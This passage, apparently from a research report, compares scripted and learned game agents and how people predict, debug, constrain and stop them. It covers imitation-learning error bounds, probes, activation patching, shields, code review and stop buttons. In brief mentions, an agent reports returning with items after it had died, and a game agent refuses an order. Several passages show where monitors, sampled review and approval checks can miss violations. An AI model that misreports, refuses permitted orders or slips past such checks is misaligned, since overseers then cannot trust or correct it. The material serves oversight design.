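The modular agent's figure stays at 79% for a longer walk if the script is just as reliable. The policy's figure falls to 5% after 100 seconds.

Real errors are not independent in either design. A long, oddly worded order is hard to parse and may also describe an object that's hard to find, so the modules tend to fail on the same orders. With the same three error rates, the true figure could be anywhere from 78%, if no two modules ever fail together, to 90%, if the other modules fail only on orders that the parser also gets wrong. Some errors also do no harm. A parser that drops "blue" still sends the bot to the right place if there is only one house.

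The assumption matters far more for the policy, because danger is concentrated in certain places, such as the edge of a cliff. If each action carries a 0.1% risk on average, the chance of surviving 300 actions could be anywhere from 70% to 99.9%, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same runs.

Most wrong actions aren't fatal, because the agent gets a chance to correct them at the next frame. GameWAM once put an ingredient in the wrong place while making a dispenser, then rearranged the grid and finished the job. Lumine outputs 30 action chunks a second. If each had an independent 0.1% risk of a fatal error, Lumine would get through a one-minute task without one only 17% of the time, far below its measured success rate on short tasks.

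However, one mistake can also make the next more likely, by taking the agent somewhere its recordings don't cover. Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for imitation learning in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state their result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

π* is the expert and π the imitator. J is the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and ε is the chance that the imitator picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. The T² arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can affect up to T steps. With T = 300 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 90. If each mistake affected only one step, the bound would be 0.3. The bound is tight in that the cost does grow with the square of T in some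 tasks.

The growth is only linear if the agent has learned from its own mistakes and can recover from them. In that case,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε now refers to the situations the imitator itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action costs if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 5, the 90 extra steps become 1.5. To get such an agent, Ross and colleagues let the imitator play, recorded what the expert would have done in the situations it reached, and trained it again on all the data. They tested this method, called DAgger, on the racing game *Super Tux Kart* and on *Super Mario Bros*. In a game where one wrong step can land the player in lava, though, u can be nearly as large as T, and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case DAgger can't improve on plain imitation.

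A later result is more optimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss behind agents like Lumine. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, it proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where D measures how much the imitator's complete runs differ from the expert's, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses between, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length T does not appear, so errors need not grow with the length of the task. But the guarantee assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert and that the agent faces the same kind of task as in the recordings. An agent that takes orders from players will often meet tasks its recordings don't contain.

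### When the agent stops

A player can predict when a script will end because its end is built in. In CraftAssist, a Move ends at its target, and a Loop ends when its stop condition is met.

A learned policy keeps choosing actions after it finishes a task unless it has learned to stop. SIMA 2 was trained to stand still after completing a task, and an agent fails some of the stricter tests if it keeps acting. These tests are meant to check whether the agent recognises that a task is complete, since an agent that wanders off is a poor starting point for the next instruction. They give a single score for completing the task and stopping afterwards, so an agent that gathers the wood and then runs away gets the same failing result as one that never finds a tree.

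SIMA 2 can also report that it has finished a task. When it reached a campfire in *ASKA*, it wrote "I found a campfire." Such reports are useful to a player, but they come from the same network that may have picked the wrong object, and the text does not necessarily drive the agent's actions.

Players will find it harder to predict when the agent will give up or get lost. What they would do themselves is a poor guide to what SIMA 2 will do, because in unfamiliar games it tends to fail by searching badly, whereas people run out of time. A player may expect the agent to search slowly but sensibly when it actually searches quickly in the wrong place.

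Fighting and hunting show a similar difference, even in the games SIMA 2 trained on. To hunt a deer in *Valheim*, a player typically has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, and a deer that escapes is hard to chase. People did much better at such tasks without a time limit, whereas SIMA 2 struggled partly with the movements themselves.

### Do people predict better from code than from watching?

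The case for scripts assumes that people can read rules and foresee what follows from them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this assumption with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs. Participants saw a small capture-the-flag map and a set of precise rules for the blue team's movements. They had to judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

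Participants correctly judged whether a rule set was valid 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid" and often missed rules that allowed the blue team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

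This result is a reason for caution about readable rules, but it doesn't settle whether people can predict a game bot from its script. Deciding whether every possible plan wins is harder than working out where a bot will walk next, and a short routine in a familiar programming language may be easier to follow than temporal logic. Nobody in the experiment watched the agent play, so it also can't show whether watching works better than reading the rules.

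Watching an agent's actions may not be enough to understand how it behaves. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted a game agent's next move at several decision points. The agent had a "paranoid" streak, a side effect of a training method in which the agent learns while still trying things out. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen bars showing the rewards the agent expected.

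How much a person gains from reading also depends on what they want to predict. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* distinguishes working out a single action by hand from reading through the whole policy. With a large decision tree, a single action can be easy to work out because each decision follows only one branch, but reading the whole tree can be tedious. The paper cites earlier user studies that found decision trees easier to understand than neural networks. CraftAssist is probably similar to a large tree. A programmer can trace one order through it, but would need much longer to learn everything it might do.

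A preview of the plan seems like a natural compromise, but the evidence for it is weak so far. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024), people set goals for a robot, and some saw a display of the resulting plan. Among the 27 who then ran their plans, those with the display reported a slightly better match between what they expected and what the robot did (p = 0.082 on a one-sided test, or about 0.16 on a two-sided test). The study also asked people afterwards whether the robot had met their expectations, rather than asking them to predict its behaviour beforehand.

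Code seems to help software observers predict what an agent will do. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents a system that represents other agents as small programs and uses those programs to predict the agents' next actions. It beat the other automated methods at predicting goal-directed agents run by language models. A program may therefore summarise an agent's behaviour well even when the agent isn't itself a program, but a person would still have to read it correctly.

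In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants watched eight-second videos of a self-driving car and chose its next actions from five options, then repeated the task with an added explanation of the car's policy. A similar study of game agents could directly compare people who read the script with people who watch ten earlier runs, by having both groups predict the same new runs. It should include questions about side effects and stopping, because people may predict the route well and still fail to predict that the agent will break a wall.

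### Can predicted frames serve as a preview?

Some newer agents, including GameWAM, learn to predict what the screen will look like next. GameWAM's predictions are a poor preview of its actions, although predictions like these seem to offer a way for a person to see what an agent will do before it acts.

GameWAM learns to predict future video alongside its actions, but when it plays, it normally generates only the actions because generating video takes time. When it was trained without learning to predict video, its average success on a set of 30 Minecraft tasks fell from 50.7% to 35.7%.

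Even if a developer switched the video on, it might not match what the agent does. In the standard version, the part that generates video of the future and the part that selects actions receive the same history but not each other's output, so the video could show a left turn while the agent turns right.

Guo and colleagues also built a version in which the two parts exchange information as they work. Its pictures are more closely connected to its actions, but they were generally blurrier, especially in fast scenes. It planned about 8 times a second instead of 12.5, and its success rate on the 30 tasks was 46.3%. It did worst in combat, with a success rate of 24%, compared with 39% for the standard version.

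The preview would also cover only 0.8 seconds of play. GameWAM plans 16 actions, carries out the first 8, and then plans again from the new picture, so the agent may never take the actions shown in the last 0.4 seconds. The preview could help a developer who pauses the game after each plan, but a player would have no time to object. CraftAssist's path search finds the whole route before the bot moves, so a program could draw the route on a map and wait for the player to agree.

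## How are faults found and repaired?

Suppose a player stands in front of a church, facing north, and types "build a tower to the left of the church". The agent builds the tower on the right. The mistake is easy to see, but a developer has to know which part of the agent caused it before repairing it.

### Tracing the tower through a modular agent

In CraftAssist, each stage passes a readable result to the next, so a developer can check the results one by one. Say the church is at (100, 64, 50). This player's left is west, and Minecraft's first coordinate increases towards the east, so the tower should be at about (88, 64, 50), but it is at (112, 64, 50).

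| What to inspect | Correct value | Sign of a fault at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Action dictionary | BUILD, direction LEFT, reference object "church" | Direction RIGHT, or no reference object |
| Result of the memory search | (100, 64, 50) | The position of some other building that a player once called a church |
| Target of the Build task | (88, 64, 50) | A different target, though the dictionary and the search result are right |
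| Blocks in the world | Around (88, 64, 50) | Blocks somewhere else, though the target is right |

The memory keeps the chat and past tasks. The parser's output depends only on the text, so running the parser again on the stored message reproduces the dictionary. The fault is in the step that produced the earliest wrong value. If the dictionary and the search result are correct but the task's target is (112, 64, 50), the mistake is in the Interpreter's rule for "left". Gray and colleagues describe this rule as a shift of coordinates relative to the speaker's point of view. A programmer might have used the bot's point of view by mistake, which would swap left and right if the bot was behind the church, facing the player.

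The developer corrects the rule, removes the tower with the Undo task and replays the message. The test passes as soon as the new task has the right target, so the bot doesn't have to build anything.

The test needs the memory as it was when the player gave the order, because the bot keeps scanning its surroundings and will record the new tower and the church as one object if they touch. The database exists only in the computer's working memory, so it disappears when the program ends unless someone has saved a copy.

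Some faults are harder to repair. If the dictionary has RIGHT where it should have LEFT, the parser is at fault. The parser is a neural network, so the developer cannot correct it by editing a line and has to add similar sentences to its training data and train it again. It is also possible that no stage is at fault. The church faces the player, so its own left side is on the player's right, and some players may have meant that side.

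### What logs and validators showed in MineNPC-Task

In *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in a program-writing agent during live play. Eight experienced Minecraft players gave it 44 tasks, such as harvesting wheat to make bread. GPT-4o divided the tasks into 216 subtasks and wrote JavaScript for each. The agent failed 71 subtasks (33%).

Each subtask has a record with its parameters, the subtasks it depends on and a criterion for success. The system saves the agent's inventory, equipment and position before and after the subtask. A validator compares the two states, checks nearby blocks and recent chat, and returns a verdict with reasons. If the subtask was to collect 20 oak logs, the validator can check whether the inventory gained 20. The system also records changes to the plan, rounds of code review, retries and use of memory, so a developer can see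 which subtask failed and what the agent tried.

| Breakdown | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 24 | An invalid position, or "NaN" (not a number) as the amount of cobblestone |
| Inventory and tools | 10 | A missing tool, or the wrong one for the job |
| Context | 7 | A request with an unclear meaning |
| Reference | 6 | "The block I'm looking at" |
| Navigation | 5 | A destination that moves or is poorly defined |

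The listed categories account for 52 of the 71 failures, leaving 19 without one. Code and inventory problems were concentrated in mining and construction, while problems with reference and context were more common when the agent was fetching items or navigating.

The categories describe where a failure appeared, which may not be where it began. A request for NaN cobblestone is classed as a code failure, but the number could already have been missing from the plan. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which divides the failures of language-model agents into ten types, warns that one faulty step can cause further errors before anyone notices a symptom. Mohan Doss and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their framework "surfaces failures without assuming causality".

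The validator can also share the planner's mistakes. It is a prompted language model, and the planner writes the success criterion for each subtask. If the planner wrongly puts the tower on the right, the criterion will probably contain the same error, and the validator will approve the result. One plan for a sand pyramid has layers of 5×5, 4×4, 3×3 and 2×2 blocks with a single block on top. A 4×4 layer can't be centred on a 5×5 layer made of whole blocks, so the agent could complete every subtask correctly and still build a lopsided pyramid.

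Players made many of the repairs themselves. Five of the eight completed a previously failed task, for example by simplifying it or giving coordinates. They wanted such corrections to last, and one said, "If I correct it once, it should remember next time." The agent stored names and preferences, but its ability to apply corrections in later sessions was limited.

A stored correction can also cause a new fault. In one of the paper's examples, the player says there are oak trees within 10 blocks. The agent reduces its search radius from 100 to 10 and saves this as a preference for later oak searches. In a sparser forest, it could miss every tree. The system tries to prevent this by marking entries as stale when the world has changed and asking again before it uses them.

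GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the 33% figure is weak evidence of how often a new agent would fail. But code errors still occur. In the Gemini agents' Ender Dragon run, 22% of the programs ended in one.

### The same tower without a log

If an end-to-end agent builds the tower on the wrong side, the developer has a recording of the screen and the key presses, and perhaps some written reasoning. There is no target to look up. At least four explanations could fit the recording:

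- Perception: the agent mistook a barn further to the right for the church, and built to the left of the barn.
- Language: the word "left" had no effect, or the wrong one.
- Memory: the agent chose the right place but lost track of it once the church was off the screen.
- Motor error: the agent was trying to reach the right place but moved or aimed badly.

*GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, sorts failures into nearly the same four groups. It notes that perception fails more in cluttered scenes and that agents with memory problems often repeat an action that isn't working. These signs help, but a wrong turn can look the same whatever caused it. The developer can separate the causes by reloading the saved game and changing one thing at a time.

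| Suspected cause | Change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Remove the barn | The tower is now on the correct side |
| Language | Replace "left" with "right" | The tower is still in the same place |
| Memory | Keep the church in view throughout | The tower is now on the correct side |
| Motor error | Put a red block on the correct spot and ask for a tower there | The agent still misses the spot |

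If the agent builds on the red block, this rules out only a motor error, because the block makes the place easier to see, describe and remember. Each test needs several runs because the agent may act differently each time. If it normally gets the tower wrong half the time, it would get two correct runs in a row by chance 25% of the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Written reasoning can help locate a fault faster. In the *Grand Theft Auto* tests, the agent's notes showed that it had identified the correct rooftop but later dropped it from its summary, which suggests a memory fault. But a note such as "I'll build on the left" wouldn't rule out a language fault, since the text may not control the key presses.

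#### Control or memory?

Developers can also look for the weak part by changing the agent's controls. They could give it a tool that builds a whole tower at a chosen position in one call. If the tower then appears on the correct side, a motor error becomes a more likely cause of the original mistake. But the tool also saves time and leaves the agent with fewer decisions to make and remember, so a better result wouldn't prove that movement was the problem.

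According to Zou, Lumine 2's recurring failures point to problems with memory and in-context learning (learning from the current session without further training) rather than control. If a player corrected such an agent after it built its first tower, the correction might be gone from its few minutes of memory by the time it built the next one. To fix this, the agent would need a longer memory or somewhere to keep lasting notes, rather than more recordings of skilled building.

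Developers can narrow down the cause of a fault by choosing what to leave out of the training data. In a test of the first Lumine, they left the second and third acts of the Mondstadt story out of the written reasoning examples but kept them in the recordings of play. According to *Lumine*, the agent did about as well on these acts as on the first. If it had done much worse, the missing reasoning examples would have been the most likely cause.

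### Reading and steering the network

Another way to find a fault in a learned agent is to examine the values inside its network. Most of this research is on robots. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read one fact from those values. For the tower, it could estimate

p(left | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is a list of internal values, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples, and σ turns the result into a probability.

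*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes on vision-language-action models to check grounding, the link between an instruction and the things in the scene. The probes decoded it more than 99% of the time, and the paper concludes that the problem lies later, in how the models produce actions. In the tower example, this would mean that the network represented the correct side but still went to the other one. But a probe only shows that information is present. The network may never use it, or may use a different version that the probe doesn't read.

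Activation patching tests for an actual effect. A researcher runs the model with "left" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the same picture with "right". During the second run, the researcher replaces the values in one part of the network with the saved ones. The effect is

E = (m_patched − m_right) / (m_left − m_right),

where m measures how strongly the model moves to the left. If E is close to 1, that part is enough to pass on nearly all of the difference between the two words. If E is close to 0, replacing that part alone does almost nothing.

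*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied patching to two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to find where different changes to an instruction take effect in the parts that produce actions. According to the paper, no earlier systematic study of this question was known, so this use of patching is still new. The paper also cites a study of five models by Grant and colleagues, in which averaging the internal values across all input positions destroyed information that the models needed for their actions, even though the original values could be reconstructed well. A tool for reading a network can therefore reconstruct its internal values well and still lose the information a developer is looking for.

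Researchers can also change internal values to steer a model while it runs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with a part of the network that adds up many fixed vectors,

Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i,

where training has set each vector v_i and the current input x determines its weight f_i. They compared the vectors with the model's vocabulary, grouped those with related meanings, and found some related to speed and direction. By setting the weights of these vectors themselves, they could change the model's actions without retraining it.

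This would be a crude repair for the tower, because strengthening "left" might make the agent prefer the left in general, but the correct side of the church depends on where the player is standing. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that such methods "fall far short of classical robotics pipelines", which engineers build on explicit models of movement and control.

These methods all require access to the network's weights. Lumine 2's developers have released its weights, training data and training recipe, and the agent and the game can run together on a single consumer graphics card. Outside researchers could therefore try the same experiments on an agent that plays commercial games.

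### What else does a repair change?

Developers would normally teach a learned agent where to put the tower by training it further. They could record people building the tower on each side of the same church, with instructions that say "left" or "right", or write a function that checks the tower's position and let the agent practise. Either kind of training can also change unrelated behaviour, because many skills depend on the same weights.

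*SIMA 2* shows that the side effects can be uneven. The table lists how the agent's scores differed from the original Gemini model's after each stage of training.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Reinforcement learning on game tasks reduced the loss in mathematics but doubled the loss in coding. Some of this may be chance, since the mathematics questions come from a contest with only 15 questions per paper. The SIMA team considers the losses minor. A player may not care about a game companion's skill at contest mathematics, but training can also damage skills that players need. Script2Play's agent, for example, got worse at dodging after it learned to run and jump.

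Editing a script can break other behavior too. CraftAssist also uses a rule for "left" to identify objects, so "the barn left of the house" means the closest barn to the left of the house from the speaker's point of view. If the code that finds objects shares a function with the code that places towers, changing that function could change which barn the bot destroys. But the developer can list every piece of code that calls the function and test each one. Nobody can list the skills that depend on a given weight in a network, so after retraining, a developer has to retest every skill that matters.

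Some learned agents allow more local repairs. MoEC adds a small trained output layer for a new situation and leaves the main network unchanged.

Critics of modular agents can reply that modules may pass their own tests and still fail together. For example, the Interpreter might give the centre of the building site as the tower's location, while the Build task treats the location as a corner. Each module passes because its tests use the same convention as the module, but together they put a tower nine blocks wide four blocks out of place in both directions. Gray and colleagues value modularity partly because many researchers can work on different components in parallel, but working separately also makes such misunderstandings more likely. Improving one module may also do little for the whole agent, as with the IGLU entry whose much better language model barely raised its building score.

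Developers therefore need to test a modular agent on complete orders as well as testing its parts. They can test a plain end-to-end agent only on complete orders. When the modular agent fails a complete order, they can compare the location in the Build task with the blocks in the world and see the four-block shift.

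## What can a person check, forbid or stop?

A developer traces a fault only after the agent has made a mistake, such as building the tower on the wrong side of the church. A person can also step in earlier, before the agent acts or while it is working. The checks they can make then depend mostly on what the agent produces between receiving the order and pressing a key.

### Before the agent acts

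CraftAssist has one such check. If a player says "destroy the house" and the Interpreter can't determine which house the player means, it can start a script that Gray and colleagues call ConfirmReferenceObject, which asks the player a question and waits for the answer. The Interpreter doesn't create the Destroy task until it has selected an object, so the agent doesn't start destroying either house before then.

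The check works because the logical form has a place for the object, and the program can count the objects in memory that fit the description. The check can't help when the parser has dropped part of the order, as with the house by the lake.

A stricter version would show the player every logical form and wait for approval. The player could then catch errors such as RIGHT in place of LEFT. But a player who approves "move to these coordinates" approves only the destination, and the Move task may still break through a wall to get there. Since CraftAssist plans its route in advance, a developer could also show the player which blocks it would break, with a message such as "This route breaks two blocks of the garden wall". If someone then builds in the bot's way, the new route would need a new approval.

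Players would soon tire of approving every action. In MineNPC-Task, by Mohan Doss and colleagues, the program-writing agent shows a one-line preview of its plan, such as going to the weapon store, choosing a pickaxe and coming back. It asks a question only when a required detail is missing ("Which pickaxe, iron or diamond?"), and it needs explicit confirmation only for destructive operations. Somebody has to decide beforehand which operations are destructive, but that can depend on where they happen. For example, the program calls the same function to break a block in a mine, where this is routine, as in a church, where it would be vandalism.

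SIMA 2 can also ask about an ambiguous request or confirm what it is going to do. But the same network writes the question and chooses the key presses, and no separate code makes it wait for an answer. Its confirmation is a weaker check than approving a logical form, because the plan it states may not control what it does.

#### Reading a program and limiting its functions

When an agent acts by writing programs, a person can read the program before it runs. In MineNPC-Task, an automatic reviewer checks each program for misused functions and missing safeguards before it runs. The reviewer is meant to catch bugs rather than harm. Mohan Doss and colleagues leave most static checks, which inspect code without running it, to future work.

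A static check could search a program for calls that break blocks. It would pass the program for walking to the blue house, which contains no such call, even though the pathfinder it uses may dig through blocks. A JavaScript program can also build a function's name while it runs, so a simple text search can miss a call.

A list of permitted functions is a firmer control, because the program receives only the functions that someone has approved and any other call fails. MineNPC-Task also forbids certain calls, such as the teleport command, but it enforces this by declaring a run invalid if it uses one. This protects the benchmark's results, but a player would want the call to fail.

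In the October 2026 Minecraft run, the ban on starting processes and writing files applied only to the programs. Faldor and colleagues report that the agents that wrote the programs also had a command line, file editing and web search on their own cloud machines. None of the programs made a network request, but the paper doesn't mention a rule that would have prevented one.

A permitted function can also do harm. An agent that mines needs to dig, so a developer can't remove its digging function. They could replace it with one that doesn't dig inside a protected area, but the new function would need the position of each block.

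#### Copying a policy into a tree that a computer can verify

A learned policy has no program to read, but developers can sometimes train a readable program to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a policy into a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each path through it ends in an action.

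VIPER builds on DAgger, with the tree as the imitator and the original network as the expert. VIPER's addition is to give each situation s a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. Suppose the network expects a reward of 10. While the ball is far away, the worst move might reduce this to 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. Just before the ball arrives, the worst move might reduce it to 0, which gives a weight of 10. VIPER then picks the second situation for training 100 times as often, so the tree learns the decisions that matter most.

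For the Atari game *Pong*, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that scored the maximum of 21 points. DAgger alone needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a simpler version of the game with one paddle, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to search for any starting position from which this tree could lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They added a node to correct this and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

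Unlike a test, a proof like this covers every starting position in a defined range, including those nobody tried. But it applies only to the tree. The original network did not have the fault that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. To benefit from the proof, a developer has to run the tree instead of the network. The proof also needs exact rules for how the ball moves, which the researchers did not have for the Atari version.

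*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to train trees for several agents at once. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through deep trees themselves, so a tree that a computer can verify may still not help a person predict the agent.

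VIPER also needs a suitable description of the game. The *Pong* tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. SIMA 2 receives about 2.8 million numbers per frame (1,280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each). A question about one pixel is nearly useless, because the church covers different pixels whenever the camera moves. People also can't write "never break a block of the church" as a rule about pixels. Someone first has to supply a fact such as "the block under the crosshair belongs to the church", either from the game's data or from a detector that can make mistakes.

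#### What a test suite can rule out

Without such a description, developers have to rely on tests. If an agent walks to the blue house 300 times under varied conditions and never breaks a wall, they can be about 95% confident that it would break one in fewer than 1% of similar runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result doesn't cover other kinds of houses or orders.

The test also has to check for damage. In commercial games, the automatic tests in *SIMA 2* mostly check for text on the screen, so an agent that broke through a wall to reach the right place could pass. The human raters who watch videos of other tasks could notice the hole, but their job is to judge whether the agent completed the task.

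### While the agent acts

#### Shields

A shield is a layer of rules that blocks unsafe actions while an agent runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield by the set of actions ∇(s) that it allows in each state s. If the policy's action π(s) is in the set, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes another action from the set.

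*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. The second kind works with an already trained policy and needs no access to the network's internals.

A shield often has to act before anything goes wrong. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The method finds such limits by treating the task as a game against the environment and allowing only actions after which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does next.

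Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but could not surface early without a rescued diver. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and scored as well as it did without the shield. The agent's network received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers from the simulator. A separate program can therefore make an end-to-end policy obey firm rules if it has access to simulator data that the policy lacks.

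To protect the church, a shield would remove "break" from ∇(s) whenever the agent is aiming at one of the church's blocks. The game server would be a good place for this rule because it handles every attempt to break a block, whether the attempt comes from a script, a model-written program or a key press. But the overseer has to control the server, and players of most commercial games don't. CraftAssist could also get stuck at the church wall unless its path search took the rule into account.

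#### Shields that work from images

Several newer shields try to work without the game's internal data. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) trained a network to predict what happens next in Atari games. Their shield uses it to simulate many possible futures and estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule. If the risk is too high, a backup policy takes over.

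They also worked out how many simulated futures the shield needs. To estimate the risk to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, it needs

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

The method needs to sample 738 futures for an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a perfect model of the game, 185 would be enough. The guarantee also requires the prediction network's error at each step to be no more than the estimate's allowed error divided by the number of steps. For predictions 15 steps ahead, that limit is 0.0067, which would be hard to confirm for a large 3D game. Nobody has to write out the game's rules, but someone still has to define the harm by labelling which states are unsafe.

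Shields for robots usually measure distances instead. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present AEGIS, which adds a safety layer to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. A second model names the most dangerous obstacle, and cameras with depth sensors locate it. The layer then chooses the movement u closest to the model's own choice u_vla:

minimise ‖u − u_vla‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

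Here h is the distance between the arm and the obstacle, and α is a function that shrinks to zero as h does. The arm can approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets close. In simulation, this made the arm more than 50% better at avoiding obstacles. The proof that the arm can't hit the obstacle assumes that the system has located it accurately, so a perception error can still cause a collision. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) updates the obstacles' positions at every step and reports up to 43% fewer collisions than earlier filters.

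Two shields from late 2026 suggest that developers still want simple rules to constrain a learned policy. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's designers added a shield with fixed rules after tests showed the limits of its learned safety layer. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) puts a guard between a navigation policy and its simulator. The guard sometimes allows a risky step so that the agent doesn't get trapped, and it offers no formal guarantee.

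Both depend on depth images and estimates of the agent's position. An ordinary game screen provides neither directly, so a similar guard for SIMA 2 would need another network to estimate them. Shields are easiest to build when the game's own model is available. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates shields automatically for small grid worlds.

#### Filtering keys and watching the screen

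A developer could add a filter to the fixed code that turns SIMA 2's text into key presses, for example to block the key that opens the chat. But blocking the left mouse button to save the church would also stop the agent from chopping trees.

The filter could be more selective if it also read the screen. SIMA 2's tests already use text recognition to detect success, and a similar program could block all clicks while the words "Delete world" or "Buy now" are visible. It would miss any danger that isn't shown as text.

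A second model could watch for those. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that an ordinary image-and-text model can spot visual signs of danger before a collision, although the paper uses these warnings for training. During play, the difficulty is speed. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs that combine a fast filter on single actions with a slower monitor that runs about once a second. Lumine can output 30 chunks of key presses between two of the monitor's checks, so the monitor could stop an agent from demolishing the whole church but probably not from breaking the first block.

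#### How much can a person read during a run?

Program-writing agents leave much more material that a person can read, but there may be too much to review. The four Gemini agents wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, or one every 35 seconds. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person 93 hours. If each agent had its own reviewer, the game would still continue during reviews, including in the dragon fight, and approving every program before it ran would add about 23 hours to the run.

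A person could choose to read less:

| Material | Number | Average time for each | What the reader would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 2,783 | 35 seconds | Anything that takes longer to understand |
| Programs that ended in an error | About 612 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | Harmful programs that ran smoothly |
| Chat messages | 229 | 7 minutes | Whatever the agents left out or got wrong |
| Shared helper functions | 42 | 39 minutes | Code written for a single occasion |

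Reading the helper functions is probably the best use of a programmer's time, because many programs use them. The chat is the easiest to follow, but it contains errors. One agent burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder and announced one second later that it was coming back with them. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

The researchers could pause or stop the run at any time, but they first had to notice a problem. A live dashboard like theirs helps people see that an agent is stuck or keeps dying, but is much less useful for spotting one program among thousands that does something it shouldn't.

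Reading a sample afterwards has the same weakness. If 5 of the 2,783 programs broke a rule, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 17% of the time, so the researchers' own sample check could easily have missed rare violations.

Automated review can keep up with the agents. A ten-second check before each program would add only about two hours to the run. The check would also need to raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of programs, a person would have to look at one an hour, which is manageable, but at 10% they would have to look at one every six minutes.

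There is little evidence on how well such a reviewer works. The Observer reported no cheating, either because there was none or because it missed some. Its instructions also barred it from intervening in the players' strategy, so it monitored the players but did not stop them. A better test would be to secretly add forbidden actions to the logs and count how many the reviewer finds. Fixed rules should handle whatever developers can specify in advance, such as forbidden functions, and the reviewer can look for other violations.

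#### What a stop button has to stop

CraftAssist's tasks are interruptible, so a person can halt the bot after any step and let it continue later. The stop button should not depend on the agent's language component, because a parser can misread a typed "stop" and a learned agent may refuse it, as Tencent's GIGA refused an order to find a car.

In the Minecraft run, a program's code could keep running in the background after its time ran out. The agents wrote a counter that made such leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their programs refer to it. An overseer shouldn't have to rely on the agents to stop leftover code, and could disconnect the character from the server instead.

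To stop an end-to-end agent, the overseer has to stop the network and release any keys it was holding down. If the forward key stays down, the character might run off a cliff. Unless the game can pause, a character that stands still in the middle of a fight will probably die, so for some games a safe stop also needs a simple fallback, such as a script that makes the character retreat.

### After the agent has acted

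CraftAssist's Undo task reverses a Build by destroying the blocks that the Build placed, which requires a record of which task changed which blocks. Undoing a tower may still leave a hole in a wall that the bot broke through on its way to the site, because the walk was a separate Move task. Undo suits creative mode, where blocks are unlimited, but in survival mode it could not bring back food that the bot had eaten.

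An end-to-end agent has no list of tasks to reverse. The player can tell it to put things back, but the agent may get that order wrong too. Otherwise, someone has to reload a saved game. The server in the Gemini run saved the world every five minutes, enough time for the four agents to run about nine programs. Restoring a save removes everything everyone has done since, including the useful work.

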